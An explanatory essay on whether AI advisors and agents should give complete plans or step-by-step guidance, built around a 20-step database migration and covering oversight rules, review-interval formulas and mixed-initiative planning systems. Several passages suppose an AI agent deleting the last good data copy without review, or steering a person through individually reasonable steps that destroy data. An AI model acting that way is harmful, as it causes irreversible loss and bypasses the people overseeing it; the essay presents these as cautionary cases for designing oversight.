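# When an AI advisor should give complete plans and when it should guide step by step

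## The choice between a complete plan and step-by-step guidance

An AI system that helps with a long task can give a complete plan or step-by-step guidance. A complete plan sets out every step before anyone carries out the first. In step-by-step guidance, the AI gives one step, waits for the result, and then chooses the next. A numbered list that arrives all at once is therefore a complete plan, however small its steps.

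The choice comes up whenever software recommends a course of action to a person. It also comes up with AI agents, which are programs in which a model does the work itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The choice affects how much control the person keeps, how early somebody notices a mistake and who is responsible for the outcome.

### A database move in 20 steps

Suppose an administrator is using an AI to help her move a company's customer database to a new server. The job has 20 steps, and step 15 deletes the old copy. Engineers write down the steps of such jobs in a document called a runbook. Amazon Web Services' *Cutover runbook template* has columns for what people will do, who will do it and when, and comes with a rollback plan, which gives instructions for reversing the move.

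| Steps | Work | What going back would take |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | List the applications that use the database; set up the new server with empty tables and access rights | Discard the new server |
| 7–11 | Copy the data; compare the two copies | Wipe the new copy and start again |
| 12–14 | Point the applications at the new server; watch them run | Switch back, and rescue whatever customers have entered since |
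| 15 | Delete the old copy | Nothing to go back to |
| 16–20 | Close old accounts, shut down the old machine, update the documentation | Nothing to go back to |

Going back becomes harder well before the deletion at step 15. Huawei Cloud's *Runbook Procedure Design* calls a rollback lossless while the new server has received no new data, and lossy once it has received data that nobody can copy back. In the example, rollback becomes lossy at step 12. Step 15 is an irreversible step, an action whose effects are impossible or very hard to undo, because the example includes no other backup. With a snapshot from before the move, a rollback pattern that AWS also describes, the deletion would be hard to undo but not final.

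Suppose the copying at step 8 garbles the delivery notes of every customer whose notes contain an accented letter. The number of records is still correct, so the comparison at step 10 doesn't detect the fault. Such faults are a standard reason for keeping the old database. *Rollback Plan*, by the database company Cockroach Labs, mentions data discrepancies, as well as performance problems that testing missed but that appear in real use.

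If the AI uses a complete plan with no review, it writes the 20 steps and carries them out in order. The counts match, the applications switch over, and within minutes the AI deletes the old copy. A warehouse clerk finds the ruined notes the next morning.

Plan approval adds one decision by the administrator, who reads the whole plan and accepts it before the AI runs it. She can see the planned deletion and remove it or postpone it for a month. But she decides before step 1, while the notes are still intact, so she can guard against the fault only if she foresees it.

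A complete plan can also have checkpoints, where work stops until a person has reviewed it and decided how to go on. If there is a checkpoint just before step 15, two days after the switch, the administrator will have the warehouse's complaints when she decides about the deletion. A checkpoint after step 6 wouldn't help with the delivery notes.

In step-by-step guidance, the AI gives step 1, learns the result, and then chooses step 2. If something odd turns up at step 11, the next step can be a repair instead of the switch. However, the process takes 20 exchanges or more, and at step 3 the administrator may not know that a deletion is coming because she has no list of steps to read.

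### How far ahead, how much on view, how long between decisions

Those four arrangements differ in three ways that arguments about them often conflate: the planning horizon, which is how many steps the AI plans before anyone carries out the next one; how much of the plan the AI shows; and how much may happen before the person decides again.

A system can plan far ahead and still act one step at a time. Controllers in chemical plants and oil refineries have worked this way since the 1980s. The controller computes a series of adjustments over a stretch of future time, makes only the first, measures the plant and computes the whole series again. An AI could handle the database move the same way, showing the administrator all 20 steps but committing only to the next one. The administrator would know about the deletion from the start, and the AI could still replan, changing the remaining steps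 in light of the results so far.

An agent can also have a short horizon and still leave the person nothing to decide. Many agents choose one action at a time, look at the result and choose another, without ever stopping for a person. *Osprey* (2025), which presents a framework for agents that run safety-critical machinery such as a particle accelerator, objects to this design because early errors can spread unchecked and because it leaves few natural points for human oversight before a costly action. It proposes that the agent make a complete plan before calling any tool, so that operators can approve, edit or reject individual steps. A longer horizon can therefore help oversight, provided someone can read the plan and act on it.

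Showing a user a plan also differs from asking for feedback on it, even if the plan is identical. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats an agent's autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. The paper's example keeps the agent's model, tools and request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) the same and varies only the user's role. When the user is a "consultant", the agent drafts a plan and revises it after the user asks for changes. When the user is an "approver", the agent displays its plan and carries on, returning to the user only for matters such as a missing password or a consequential action.

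Claude Code, a programming agent, offers several of these combinations. According to Anthropic, its maker, the agent in plan mode explores the files and writes a plan, normally without editing any source code until the user approves. The user can edit the plan in a text editor. When approving it, the user chooses either to let the agent proceed while a second model screens its actions or to review each edit individually. Both options have the same horizon and display, and differ only in how much work the agent does between the user's decisions.

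That last option is step approval, in which a person decides before each action whether to allow it. It is easy to confuse with step-by-step guidance. An administrator who approves the 20 steps of a fixed plan one by one can refuse any of them, but unless someone revises the plan, step 12 is still the switch to the new server, whatever happened at step 11.

### Advice that a person carries out, and agents that act

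In an advisory setting, the AI recommends steps and a person carries them out. The administrator types each command herself, waits for it to finish and sees the server's output. She can halt the move by not typing the next command. These pauses come from doing the work by hand, so nobody has to design them. But if she pastes all 20 commands into a single script and runs it, she loses the pauses even though she is still the one acting.

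In an agentic setting, the AI carries out the steps itself. Anthropic describes an agent as a model that directs its own processes and use of tools. It plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person's input. In the company's example, an agent files receipts from a business trip, and the expense system flags a hotel bill as over the nightly limit. The agent doesn't know the limit, so it might ask whether to fetch the expense policy before it tries again. The loop doesn't require it to ask, so developers have to either train the model to do so or build a stop into the software around it.

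Developers have a choice of where to put it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models, describes three common patterns:

- The agent asks before every potentially consequential action. In the database move, it would ask before step 15.
- The agent acts and then shows the result for inspection. That suits the copying in steps 7 to 9, and is useless for a deletion.
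- The agent runs freely until a risk signal appears, such as an irreversible operation or low confidence. The deletion would set off such a signal. The garbled delivery notes probably wouldn't.

This kind of stop depends on the action being classified correctly. *Magentic-UI* (2025) presents a system in which developers label each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, scrolling a page never is, and clicking a button may be. The system asks the user before running "always" actions and runs "never" actions immediately. For "maybe" actions, a separate language model decides whether to ask. If the agent deletes the old database by clicking a button on a web page, that second model could be what decides whether to consult the administrator.

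Another approach is to agree on limits beforehand. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, called for a "scope of autonomy" that user and assistant both understand, covering the sub-goals the assistant may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must pause. In one example, the assistant confirms the dates, hotel area, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit before booking a user's trip to London. For the database move, a scope might let the AI create tables and copy data until Friday evening but require it to stop before deleting anything. The 2025 edition also recommended backups and dry runs before irreversible steps. OpenAI has since reorganised the document around five values, as it announced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

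An AI advisor can pause too often. The 2025 edition warned that asking users to confirm trivial actions could teach them to accept everything. This is usually called approval fatigue, the decline in attention when people face too many requests for approval. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith count it as an error to check in more than a simple agentic task requires, and also to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even when a user has asked for them.

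Much of the literature places systems on a scale of autonomy instead of sorting them into advisory and agentic, and the labels can confuse newcomers. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, includes both the scale by Feng and colleagues and an older one by Morris and colleagues. The "consultant" on the older scale is an AI that contributes when a human calls on it, whereas for Feng and colleagues it is the user, and the agent leads the work.

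### Measuring control, error recovery and accountability

Human control means that the person can understand the work, change it and stop it. The European Union's AI Act divides oversight into roughly these abilities. The European Commission's *Article 14* text, consolidated to July 2026, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing them to monitor the system, interpret its output, disregard, override or reverse that output, and halt the system in a safe state. Providers must also enable these people to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system, that is, to accept its proposals when they are wrong, particularly if it only supplies information or recommendations for somebody else's decision. The article applies only to high-risk systems, but its list is a usable definition for other systems too.

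Each ability can be tested. To test whether the administrator understands the plan, an evaluator can ask her before step 7 what step 15 will remove, and compare her answer with the plan. To test whether she can change it, the evaluator can count how many of the remaining steps she can alter, and check that the AI follows the altered version. To test whether she can stop it safely, the evaluator can count the actions that still run after she gives the order, and check the state they leave behind. A halt in the middle of step 12 is prompt but unsafe, because it leaves half the applications on each server. The results of the three tests can differ. At the top of the scale by Feng and colleagues, for example, the user is an "observer" who can read the agent's activity logs and press an emergency off-switch but can't change anything.

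Assessing error recovery requires knowing both how long an error goes unnoticed, in steps or hours, and how hard it is to undo. An error that goes unnoticed for longer can still be easier to undo. Someone who finds the garbled notes four days after step 8 has lost some work, because the old copy is still in place, while someone who finds them a minute after step 15 has lost the notes. Earlier preparation also affects how hard an error is to undo. AWS's *Oracle database migration to PostgreSQL post-production support* lists several ways to abandon a new system. The crudest is to roll back and lose all the new data. Staff can also re-enter the new transactions in the old system or migrate the new data back. The most careful option is to copy every change back to the old system continuously until a trial period ends, which lets the company return to it easily for as long as it is willing to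 run both.

Finally, accountability depends on whether anyone can show afterwards who decided what, and on what information. A reviewer can measure it by picking an action from the log, such as the deletion, and checking for a record of who allowed it, when, and what that person had on the screen. A runbook in AWS's form supplies names and times. OpenAI's 2025 text recommended recording each scope in a semi-structured form, with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost, so that others could audit it. It is harder to reconstruct what the person knew. The administrator's approval of the full plan at nine in the morning proves that she accepted a deletion, but not that she accepted the loss of the delivery notes, which were still in good order then.

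### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence are relevant to the choice, and they measure different things. Given numbers for the risk and the damage, we can use theory to calculate when a stop is worth the interruption, and the database move is simple enough for such a calculation. Systems in which people and computers plan together show that a design can work. Tests of agents usually score whether the agent finishes the task, often with no person involved. Experiments with pilots, supervisors of agents and people who follow advice can measure what a person notices or misses. Usage records cover real work but lack a comparison group. Incidents, including real deletions of data, show that a failure can happen but not how often. Laws and company rules determine who is responsible for a plan, not whether the plan was good.

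## Theory: when to commit to a plan and when to stop and check

Researchers have long disagreed about how far a plan can direct what people do afterwards. If circumstances always change in ways the plan didn't anticipate, an AI's complete plan for the database move is only a rough guide. If plans do direct the work, stopping to rethink them has a downside, and we can try to calculate when the benefit outweighs it.

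### What a plan is for

Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), the report behind her 1987 book of the same name, opens by contrasting two navigators. The European charts a course and works to stay on it. If something unexpected happens, he changes the plan before responding. The navigator from Truk, in Micronesia, starts with an island he wants to reach and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water on the hull. He can point to the island at any moment, but he can't describe his course.

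Suchman claims that everyone, including the European navigator, acts like the Trukese navigator. People make plans beforehand and give tidy accounts afterwards, but what they do in between depends on circumstances that no plan contains. A plan is one resource they use, and it doesn't determine what they do. Suchman compares a plan to a map, which can leave out most of what is there because the traveller will see the terrain.

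Suchman's evidence came from filming people as they used a large photocopier with a computerised help system. The system displayed instructions and detected a few effects of users' actions, such as paper arriving in the feeder. In one session, two people wanted four copies of a three-page document but put in only the first page. The machine made four copies of that page and displayed the next instruction, which the users took as confirmation that they had done the step correctly. Suchman found that by the time such an error was noticed, its source was difficult or impossible to reconstruct.

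The copier guided its users in stages, but this didn't help them because nothing it detected between stages could reveal the mistake. An agent that reads a server's output has much more information than a few paper sensors provide, but it can still miss a mistake for the same reason. In the database move, the record count at step 10 matches whether or not the delivery notes are legible.

The philosopher Michael Bratman's work amounts to a reply to Suchman, though he wasn't writing against her. *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman, 1987) treats intentions as parts of partial plans that organise a person's activity over time. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turns this idea into a design for artificial agents. The design starts from the fact that the world may change while an agent thinks. An agent that weighed every option at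 every moment would keep basing its decisions on outdated facts.

Committing to a plan reduces this work. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting only has to work out how to get there. She can ignore options that would make her miss it and plan the rest of her day around it. Other people can rely on the plan too. The warehouse manager can bring in extra staff for the weekend of the database move only if the date is settled.

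Bratman and colleagues argue that to do this job, a plan has to be fairly stable, or the agent will deliberate as much as it would without one. It also has to be revocable, because the agent made it without knowing everything. And it should be partial, since details about the distant future often aren't worth working out. Bratman and Suchman agree on that last point, but they disagree about how much a plan settles once someone has adopted it.

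Plans should be stable but also revocable, and Bratman and colleagues use an imaginary repair robot called Rosie to show how these aims conflict. Rosie goes to fix a dead computer screen, carrying a replacement tube. If she finds that somebody has turned the contrast down, reconsidering the plan saves an expensive part. If she finds that the old tube can be repaired, and that repair is slightly better than replacement, comparing the two may take more time than the improvement is worth. Making Rosie reconsider less often would waste less time on cases like the repairable tube, but she would miss more cases like the contrast knob, so no setting avoids both kinds of mistake.

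### Bold and cautious agents

How often an agent should reconsider its plan is therefore an empirical question. Kinny and Georgeff (1991) studied it in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* by simulating agents in a simplified version of Tileworld, a grid on which holes appear and disappear. An agent scores by reaching a hole before it vanishes, and the grid keeps changing while the agent plans its route.

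Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the grid changed and how often the agent reconsidered its plan. A "bold" agent carried out its whole plan before reconsidering, while a "cautious" agent reconsidered at every opportunity. Bold agents did better in slowly changing worlds, because the cautious ones spent their time rechecking plans that were still good. In fast-changing worlds the cautious agents did better, because they soon stopped heading for holes that no longer existed. The longer it took to replan, the weaker the case for doing it often. Agents that kept to their plans but reconsidered after particular events, such as the disappearance of the hole they were heading for, did better than agents that ignored such events.

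In the database move, little changes before step 12 unless the AI changes it, so a bold agent would lose little by not stopping to check. After the switch, customers enter orders all day, so a plan written on Monday may be out of date by Tuesday.

The simulation leaves out much of what makes the choice hard in practice. A wasted trip across the grid only delayed the agent, and no step destroyed anything. The agents also reconsidered on their own, which took computing time but nobody's attention. When a person has to reconsider the plan, each check is a greater burden, and how much greater depends on what the person is doing.

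### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) gave a rule for deciding when software should interrupt. His test program, LookOut, ran alongside Microsoft's email software. It read each message the user opened, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar with its best guess filled in.

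Call that probability p. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is for the user, and the program compares two averages:

- Acting: p × (utility of acting when the user wants it) + (1 − p) × (utility of acting when the user doesn't)
- Not acting: p × (utility of not acting when the user wants action) + (1 − p) × (utility of not acting when the user doesn't)

The two averages are equal at one value of p, which Horvitz writes as p*. The program should act when p is above p* and leave the user alone when it is below. Asking is a third option with its own average. It is usually better than an unwanted action and worse than doing what the user wanted, so it tends to have the highest average at intermediate values of p. That produces two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking, and a higher one between asking and acting.

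The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold for acting should be higher. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, and the threshold falls. LookOut let users enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

Under this rule, the AI needs more confidence to act without asking when a step is irreversible, like the deletion at step 15. Suppose the AI isn't sure whether the administrator wants the old copy deleted today, and p is the probability that she does. Let one step-time be the time an average step takes. In this invented example, asking takes 2 step-times, leaving the copy in place when she wanted it gone loses 10, and deleting it when she wanted to keep it loses 500. Asking is better than doing nothing when 10p is more than 2, so p must be above 20%. Deleting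 without asking is better than asking only when 500 × (1 − p) is less than 2, so p must be above 99.6%. For a step that would take 10 step-times to undo, such as creating an unwanted table, the upper threshold would be 80%.

Horvitz also recommends "doing less" under uncertainty, if the smaller action is correct and saves the user the trouble of undoing a larger one. When LookOut couldn't determine the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar to a suitable week. An AI unsure about deleting the old database could make it read-only, which achieves part of the aim and is easy to reverse.

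The rule depends on the estimate of p, which covers only what the user wants. In the database example, the administrator may well want the deletion, and have said so in writing, while the delivery notes are ruined. An AI could be 99.9% sure, correctly, that she wants the deletion and still destroy the last good copy.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, object that Horvitz's approach handles single decisions, whereas in long tasks an agent's steps depend on one another and their downsides accumulate. They watched eight people supervise agents and saw a recurring sequence in which people checked the result, looked for the faulty step, corrected it and had the agent redo the rest. Their model places confirmations to minimise the expected time for that whole sequence. In a test with 48 people, tasks took 13.54% less time than with a single confirmation at the end.

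### How many steps between reviews

Shakey, an early robot that the Stanford Research Institute began developing in the mid-1960s, timed its checks by accumulated error. After each move, it updated its estimated position as if the move had gone as planned and added a margin of error. Once the total error was large enough, Suchman recounts, the monitoring program triggered a camera to locate the robot.

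A simple model of the database move uses the same idea. Its numbers are illustrative and don't describe any particular agent. Suppose that a review happens every k steps and takes as long as c steps. Suppose also that each step has probability e of going wrong unnoticed, and that all the work from the faulty step until the next review is wasted.

Reviewing then costs c/k per step. An error in the first of the k steps wastes all k of them, and an error in the last wastes one, so the average waste is (k + 1)/2 steps. Errors happen at a rate of e per step, which gives a total cost per step of about

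c/k + e(k + 1)/2

Longer gaps between reviews reduce the time spent reviewing but increase the work lost after a failed step. The total is lowest when the gap is about √(2c/e) steps, where c is the length of a review measured in steps and e is the fraction of steps that fail. If 1% of steps fail and a review takes as long as 2 steps, the best gap is √(4/0.01), or 20 steps. If 4% of steps fail and a review takes half as long as a step, the best gap is √(1/0.04), or 5 steps.

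| Review every | Cost per step if e = 1% and c = 2 | Cost per step if e = 4% and c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 2.010 | 0.540 |
| 5 steps | 0.430 | 0.220 |
| 10 steps | 0.255 | 0.270 |
| 20 steps | 0.205 | 0.445 |

In the left-hand column, reviewing after every step costs nearly ten times as much as reviewing once every 20 steps. But the cost changes slowly near the best gap between reviews. Reviewing every 10 steps instead of every 20 adds about a quarter to the cost, so rough guesses of e and c are good enough.

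The square root comes from computing. *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (Young, 1974) estimates how often a long computer job should save its state so that a failure doesn't send it back to the beginning. Programmers call each saved state a checkpoint, though no person reviews anything there. Young's formula for the best interval between saves is √(2 × time to save × average time between failures). The IBM 360/50 installation he knew took 15 seconds to save and failed every 14.72 hours on average, so its best interval was about 21 minutes. According to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), people have used the formula for fifty years.

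Young assumed that operators notice a failure about when it happens. A crash loses the work done since the last save, while a silent error wastes the work done between the error and the next review. On average, each wastes about half an interval of work, so the same square root appears in both problems.

### Where the assumptions fail

The model treats errors as independent, but they often aren't. Young treated failures as random, though he remarked that they cluster in practice "because you think you have the cause of the failure fixed, but you don't". If an AI has misunderstood how the old database stores accented letters, it may get steps 8, 9 and 11 wrong for the same reason. Finding an error at one review is therefore a good reason to hold the next review sooner.

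*Cadence* (2026) gives evidence that no single inspection interval suits every run. In its experiment, a language model inspected a coding agent's work every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps and added advice. Among runs that were going badly, the share of problems solved fell from 23.87% with inspections every 3 steps to 14.19% with inspections every 15. Among healthy runs, it was at least 88.28% at every interval. Because the inspector was a model, the results are evidence about the error rate e but not about human attention.

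Another assumption is that the reviewer finds every error, but people supervising language-model agents miss some. Suppose each review catches a share q of the errors present, and a missed error is equally likely to be caught at the next review. The best gap then shrinks to √(2c/e) × √(q/(2 − q)). The 20-step gap becomes about 16 steps if the reviewer catches 80% of errors, and about 12 if the reviewer catches half.

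That correction assumes that reviewers stay equally attentive however often they review. Approval fatigue makes them less attentive, and time pressure can too, according to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026). If halving the gap between reviews also halves the share of errors each one catches, the additional reviews may be worthless. Repeated reviews also don't help when the reviewer can't recognize the fault. An administrator who doesn't know what the delivery notes should look like will miss it each time.

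The formula is also accurate only when e × k is small, because it counts some wasted steps twice when two errors fall in the same stretch. With 1% errors and a gap of 20, it predicts 2.1 wasted steps per stretch, while an exact calculation gives 2.0. With 4% errors and the same gap, it predicts 8.4, while the exact figure is 6.6. It therefore overstates the harm from long gaps when errors are common, though it still gives the right direction.

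Spacing reviews evenly is also an assumption. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, prove that under certain conditions, when the number of reviews is fixed, they should come early, with gaps that never get shorter. They model an agent that only partly knows what the person wants. The error in each new piece of its work grows with the distance from the last review, and this growth follows the same pattern after every review. Each review reduces the error in the pieces it covers by a fixed proportion. They also assume that later reviews take more effort because there is more to read. If every review took the same effort, the best schedule in their model would be evenly spaced.

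Their condition is plausible for a literature review or a web page, the two kinds of work they tested the principle on. It fits the database move less well, because checking step 14 needn't mean rereading steps 1 to 13, and the move includes a step that nobody can revise.

### Before the deletion

Both schedules calculated above fail at step 15, when the AI deletes the old copy. A review every 20 steps comes after the job is over. With a review every 5 steps, the third comes just after the deletion. The model fails here because it counts every error as wasted work that somebody can redo.

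The deletion needs its own calculation. With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance that at least one of the 14 earlier steps has failed is 1 − 0.99¹⁴, or about 13%. Suppose that deleting the old copy after such a failure means reconstructing customer records by hand, which takes 500 step-times, and that a review just before step 15 catches 80% of failures. The review takes 2 step-times and saves an average of 0.13 × 0.8 × 500, or about 52.

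The margin is wide enough that the review would still be worthwhile if some of these assumptions were wrong. Most errors in the early steps wouldn't make the deletion harmful. A mistake in the list of applications, for example, wouldn't affect the delivery notes. If only one failure in ten mattered, the review would still save about 5 step-times. And if every failure mattered, a reviewer who caught only 4% of them would be worthwhile.

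The margin disappears if the review has no chance of finding the fault, as with an approval before step 1 or a glance at the record counts. A checkpoint two days after the switch does better, mainly because of the delay, but the review is still needed to turn the warehouse's complaints into a decision.

Research on silent errors in computers leads to a similar conclusion. In *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) point out that a machine can keep only a limited number of saved states. If a corruption is discovered late, every stored state may already contain it, making recovery impossible. They therefore calculate a minimum interval between saves, because saving too often pushes out the old, clean states. Their alternative is to verify the data, which takes time but removes the risk of an irrecoverable failure in their model. The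 old database is the administrator's last clean state, and she can likewise keep it longer or check the new copy properly before deleting the old one.

### When every step is sensible and the plan is bad

The arguments so far support more checking as errors become more common or more harmful. But checking between steps cannot find failures in which no step is faulty.

Suppose the AI guides the administrator through the database move one step at a time. It suggests skipping the software that would copy new orders back to the old server, because the tests have gone well and the software takes half a day to set up. It suggests switching over on Friday evening, when the fewest customers are online. On Sunday it suggests deleting the old copy, because the storage contract renews at midnight and nobody has reported a problem. Each suggestion is reasonable, and even a perfect reviewer of single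 steps might approve all three. But following all three deletes the old data before the warehouse opens on Monday, when the first person who reads delivery notes comes to work.

Someone reading the complete plan, with its dates, could see that the trial period contained no working days. Bratman and colleagues give a smaller example, in which a person intends to spend all their cash at lunch and also to buy a book with cash that afternoon. Either intention is fine alone, so the person can find the conflict only by considering them together. Similarly, a pilot in a flight-planning experiment ended up with a poor route by choosing it leg by leg.

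*Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents* argues that an agent should choose its actions indirectly, by choosing the plans that prescribe them. It also argues that a realistic agent can't look for the best possible plan, because it has limited resources and can't straightforwardly rank plans by expected value. The paper instead proposes "locally global" planning, in which the agent works on small plans but judges each by what it adds to the overall plan.

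A complete plan reveals such conflicts only if it is detailed enough. Bratman and colleagues note that spending the cash at lunch doesn't necessarily conflict with a plan to buy a book, because the buyer might use a credit card. The conflict appears once the plan includes paying with that cash. Similarly, a 20-step list without dates would look harmless to the administrator. To spot the conflict, she would need to know which days the AI meant to switch and delete, and when the warehouse opens.

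Two of Suchman's photocopier users had a related problem. They wanted five copies of a bound document. The procedure, which an opening screen had outlined, was to make one loose copy first and then run that through the feeder. When a single copy came out, they concluded that something had gone wrong and stopped, although the job was going as the designers intended. They could see the result of the step they had just finished, but without the rest of the plan in mind they couldn't tell whether it was right.

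## Systems in which people and computers plan together

The photocopier users had lost sight of the plan, and the machine could detect very little of what they were doing. Since the 1990s, researchers have built systems for mixed-initiative planning, in which a person and a computer can each propose, change or reject parts of a single shared plan. Horvitz's thresholds determine when a program should interrupt, but sharing a plan also requires that both can read and edit it.

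Nearly all the evidence about these systems comes from the people who built them. They can show that a system works and watch experts use it, but they seldom test it against a version that differs in only one respect, so it's often unclear which part of the design helped.

### Train routes by conversation

The TRAINS project at the University of Rochester began by recording conversations in which one person played the part of the computer. Ferguson, one of the project's builders, counts 98 dialogues by 34 speakers, about six and a half hours in total. The person playing the computer was perceptive and helpful, and the language was complicated. The team therefore aimed for software with simpler language and less capable problem solving, and tried to make its limits apparent to users.

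In TRAINS-95, the user looked at a map of cities on a screen and planned routes by talking to the program. Speech recognition was poor, so the program began each turn by correcting statistically likely errors. It then parsed what it could and used the dialogue so far to interpret the rest, as Allen, Miller and colleagues (1996) explain in *Robust Understanding in a Dialogue System*. A half-finished plan helps with this interpretation. If a train's route already reaches Cleveland, for example, "then on to Albany" extends it, even though the user names neither the train nor the starting point.

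*A Robust System for Natural Spoken Dialogue*, by Allen, Miller and colleagues, measured how long people took and how good their final routes were. It reports that everyone could solve problems after minimal training. The same people used both speech and a keyboard, and speech was considerably more efficient even though the recogniser got about 30% of words wrong. People planned in dialogue with the program in both conditions, so the comparison doesn't show whether they would have done better or worse alone.

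Ferguson, Allen and Miller report in *TRAINS-95* that more than 100 people had used the system at conferences, in workshops and in experiments. They found that traditional planning technology played no major role in the system, and that it was hard to see where it would fit. One likely reason is that a traditional planner takes a complete goal and returns a complete plan, while a person in conversation gives part of a goal, then changes their mind after seeing a route.

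The project's successor, TRIPS (The Rochester Interactive Planning System), combined speech with graphical displays for transport logistics. At demonstrations, visitors tried it with only rudimentary guidance. This is good evidence that newcomers could use the system, but it doesn't show whether their plans were good.

### A day's work on Mars

NASA's operators used MAPGEN to plan the daily activities of Spirit and Opportunity, the two rovers that landed on Mars in January 2004. Each Martian day, the team on Earth had 19.5 hours to study the latest data, choose observations, make a plan and prepare the commands. Scientists asked for more than a rover could do so that no capacity would go to waste.

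An operator, the Tactical Activity Planner, used MAPGEN to fit these requests into a plan. The operator then presented the plan at an approval meeting, where scientists and mission specialists criticised it and decided whether to accept it. The operator therefore had to understand the plan well enough to defend it.

*Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, describes how the program kept a plan valid while the operator edited it. MAPGEN stored start and end times as variables linked by constraints. It used the constraints to calculate the earliest and latest possible value of each time, and any value in that range belonged to at least one valid plan.

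Suppose scientists want three readings of atmospheric haze between 10:00 and 12:00, at least 30 minutes apart, and that each reading takes no time. The first can happen between 10:00 and 11:00, the second between 10:30 and 11:30, and the third between 11:00 and 12:00. The current schedule is 10:00, 10:40 and 11:15. MAPGEN would let the operator drag the second reading only within its range. If the operator dropped it at 11:00, the third reading would be too close, so MAPGEN would move the third to 11:30 and leave the first at 10:00. MAPGEN chose the valid schedule closest to the previous one to preserve the operator's earlier choices.

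MAPGEN added other constraints itself. For example, a rover mustn't move its arm while driving, so MAPGEN had to schedule one activity before the other, though the order might be arbitrary. An ordinary move kept that order, so dragging one activity into the other pushed the other along. A "super-move" suspended the ordering until the operator had finished, so the two activities could change places.

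This method worked only for plans that broke no rules. Operators sometimes wanted to break a rule temporarily while they rearranged a plan, but MAPGEN couldn't calculate the ranges while the rule was broken. The developers designed a way to switch rules off and on again but never had the chance to build it.

Operators could choose how much to automate. "Plan all" produced an entire plan from the day's requests. "Plan selected goals" added a few chosen observations to the existing plan. "Place selected goals" put one activity as close as possible to a time the operator picked.

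"Plan all" met its developers' goal of fitting nearly as many observations as possible into each plan, but operators rarely used it. According to Bresina and colleagues, the plans had no intuitive structure, which made them hard to explain at the approval meeting. They also didn't reflect preferences that nobody had been able to encode, such as spacing three readings as widely as possible instead of just 30 minutes apart. When operators added observations a few at a time, the result was similar, but they understood the plan as it grew and could adjust it along the way. They also had a usable plan at almost any moment, which helped when a deadline was approaching.

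This account comes from the developers and doesn't include counts of how often operators used each command. Operators built the plan in stages, but the rover still received commands for a whole day, so MAPGEN is better evidence about plan approval than about step-by-step guidance. It shows that a person who has to answer for a complete plan may need to build it in pieces small enough to understand.

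Bresina and colleagues thought explanation was MAPGEN's clearest shortcoming. When an activity wouldn't fit in the plan, the program could list a set of conflicting constraints, but the list might contain hundreds. Only the developers used these lists during planning, and they used them to debug the program. Two kinds of summarising later cut typical lists to about a tenth of their length.

With a language model, people can also question a planner in their own words. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), 131 participants planned a parent's afternoon by choosing which goals to keep, and 66 of them could question the planner this way. As in the Mars case, the planner had no information about how much each goal was worth to the user.

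MAPGEN also has evidence from use in a real mission, which a laboratory study can't supply. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* (Bresina, 2007) reports that the mission was still using MAPGEN after more than two years, and that lessons from it had influenced the design of the planning system for the next rover.

### Whole plans and single suggestions in a cockpit

Pilots in a helicopter simulator also preferred small additions. *Cooperation of Human and Artificial Intelligence on the Planning and Execution* (Strenzke, 2019) describes an experiment in which eight German Army pilots flew troop transports while directing three reconnaissance drones. An assistant program sometimes suggested a single drone task and sometimes proposed an entirely new mission plan.

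Pilots rated both kinds of advice on a scale from −3 to +3. Single suggestions averaged 1.7 for making sense and 1.2 for raising efficiency, while complete plans averaged 0.3 and 0. However, only four pilots rated the complete plans, and they disagreed widely, partly because some of those plans included pointless detours. Complete plans from a better planner might have scored as well as the single suggestions.

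Strenzke also ran two planners in the background, one that completed whatever tasks the pilot had entered and one that planned without the pilot's input. The second produced better plans by the program's own cost measure, but that measure left out the chance that enemy forces would appear on the main route. The pilots usually sent two drones along that route and the third along an alternative, which the program counted as wasteful. MAPGEN's operators had also found that a planner could do well on a score that left out something they cared about.

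The pilots were also asked whether it would have helped for the system to plan only about ten minutes ahead. Their average rating was −1.6, rising to 0.5 if the shorter horizon made planning faster. They were content (1.5) with an incomplete drone plan if it covered the next goals. Opinions varied a lot, but on average the pilots seem to have wanted plans that looked far ahead and left some details open, much as Bratman and colleagues recommended. Pilots felt less time pressure with the assistant, but the drones scouted the route no better.

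### Agents that share a plan with the user

Language models made it possible to write a shared plan in ordinary sentences. Magentic-UI, a research prototype that Microsoft released in 2025, can browse the web, run code and handle files. Its lead agent writes a list of steps, after first asking a question if the request is unclear. The user can edit the list directly or ask for changes, and no step runs until the user accepts the list.

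Once work begins, the lead agent repeatedly checks whether the current step is complete and whether the plan needs replacing. It sends any new plan back to the user for approval. The user can also pause the agent, take over its browser to fix something, and hand it back. The agent can ask for help but is instructed to try hard on its own first. Risky actions require separate approval.

*Magentic-UI* reports a test on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose tasks need web searches, files and code. A second language model simulated the user.

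| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 30.3% | – |
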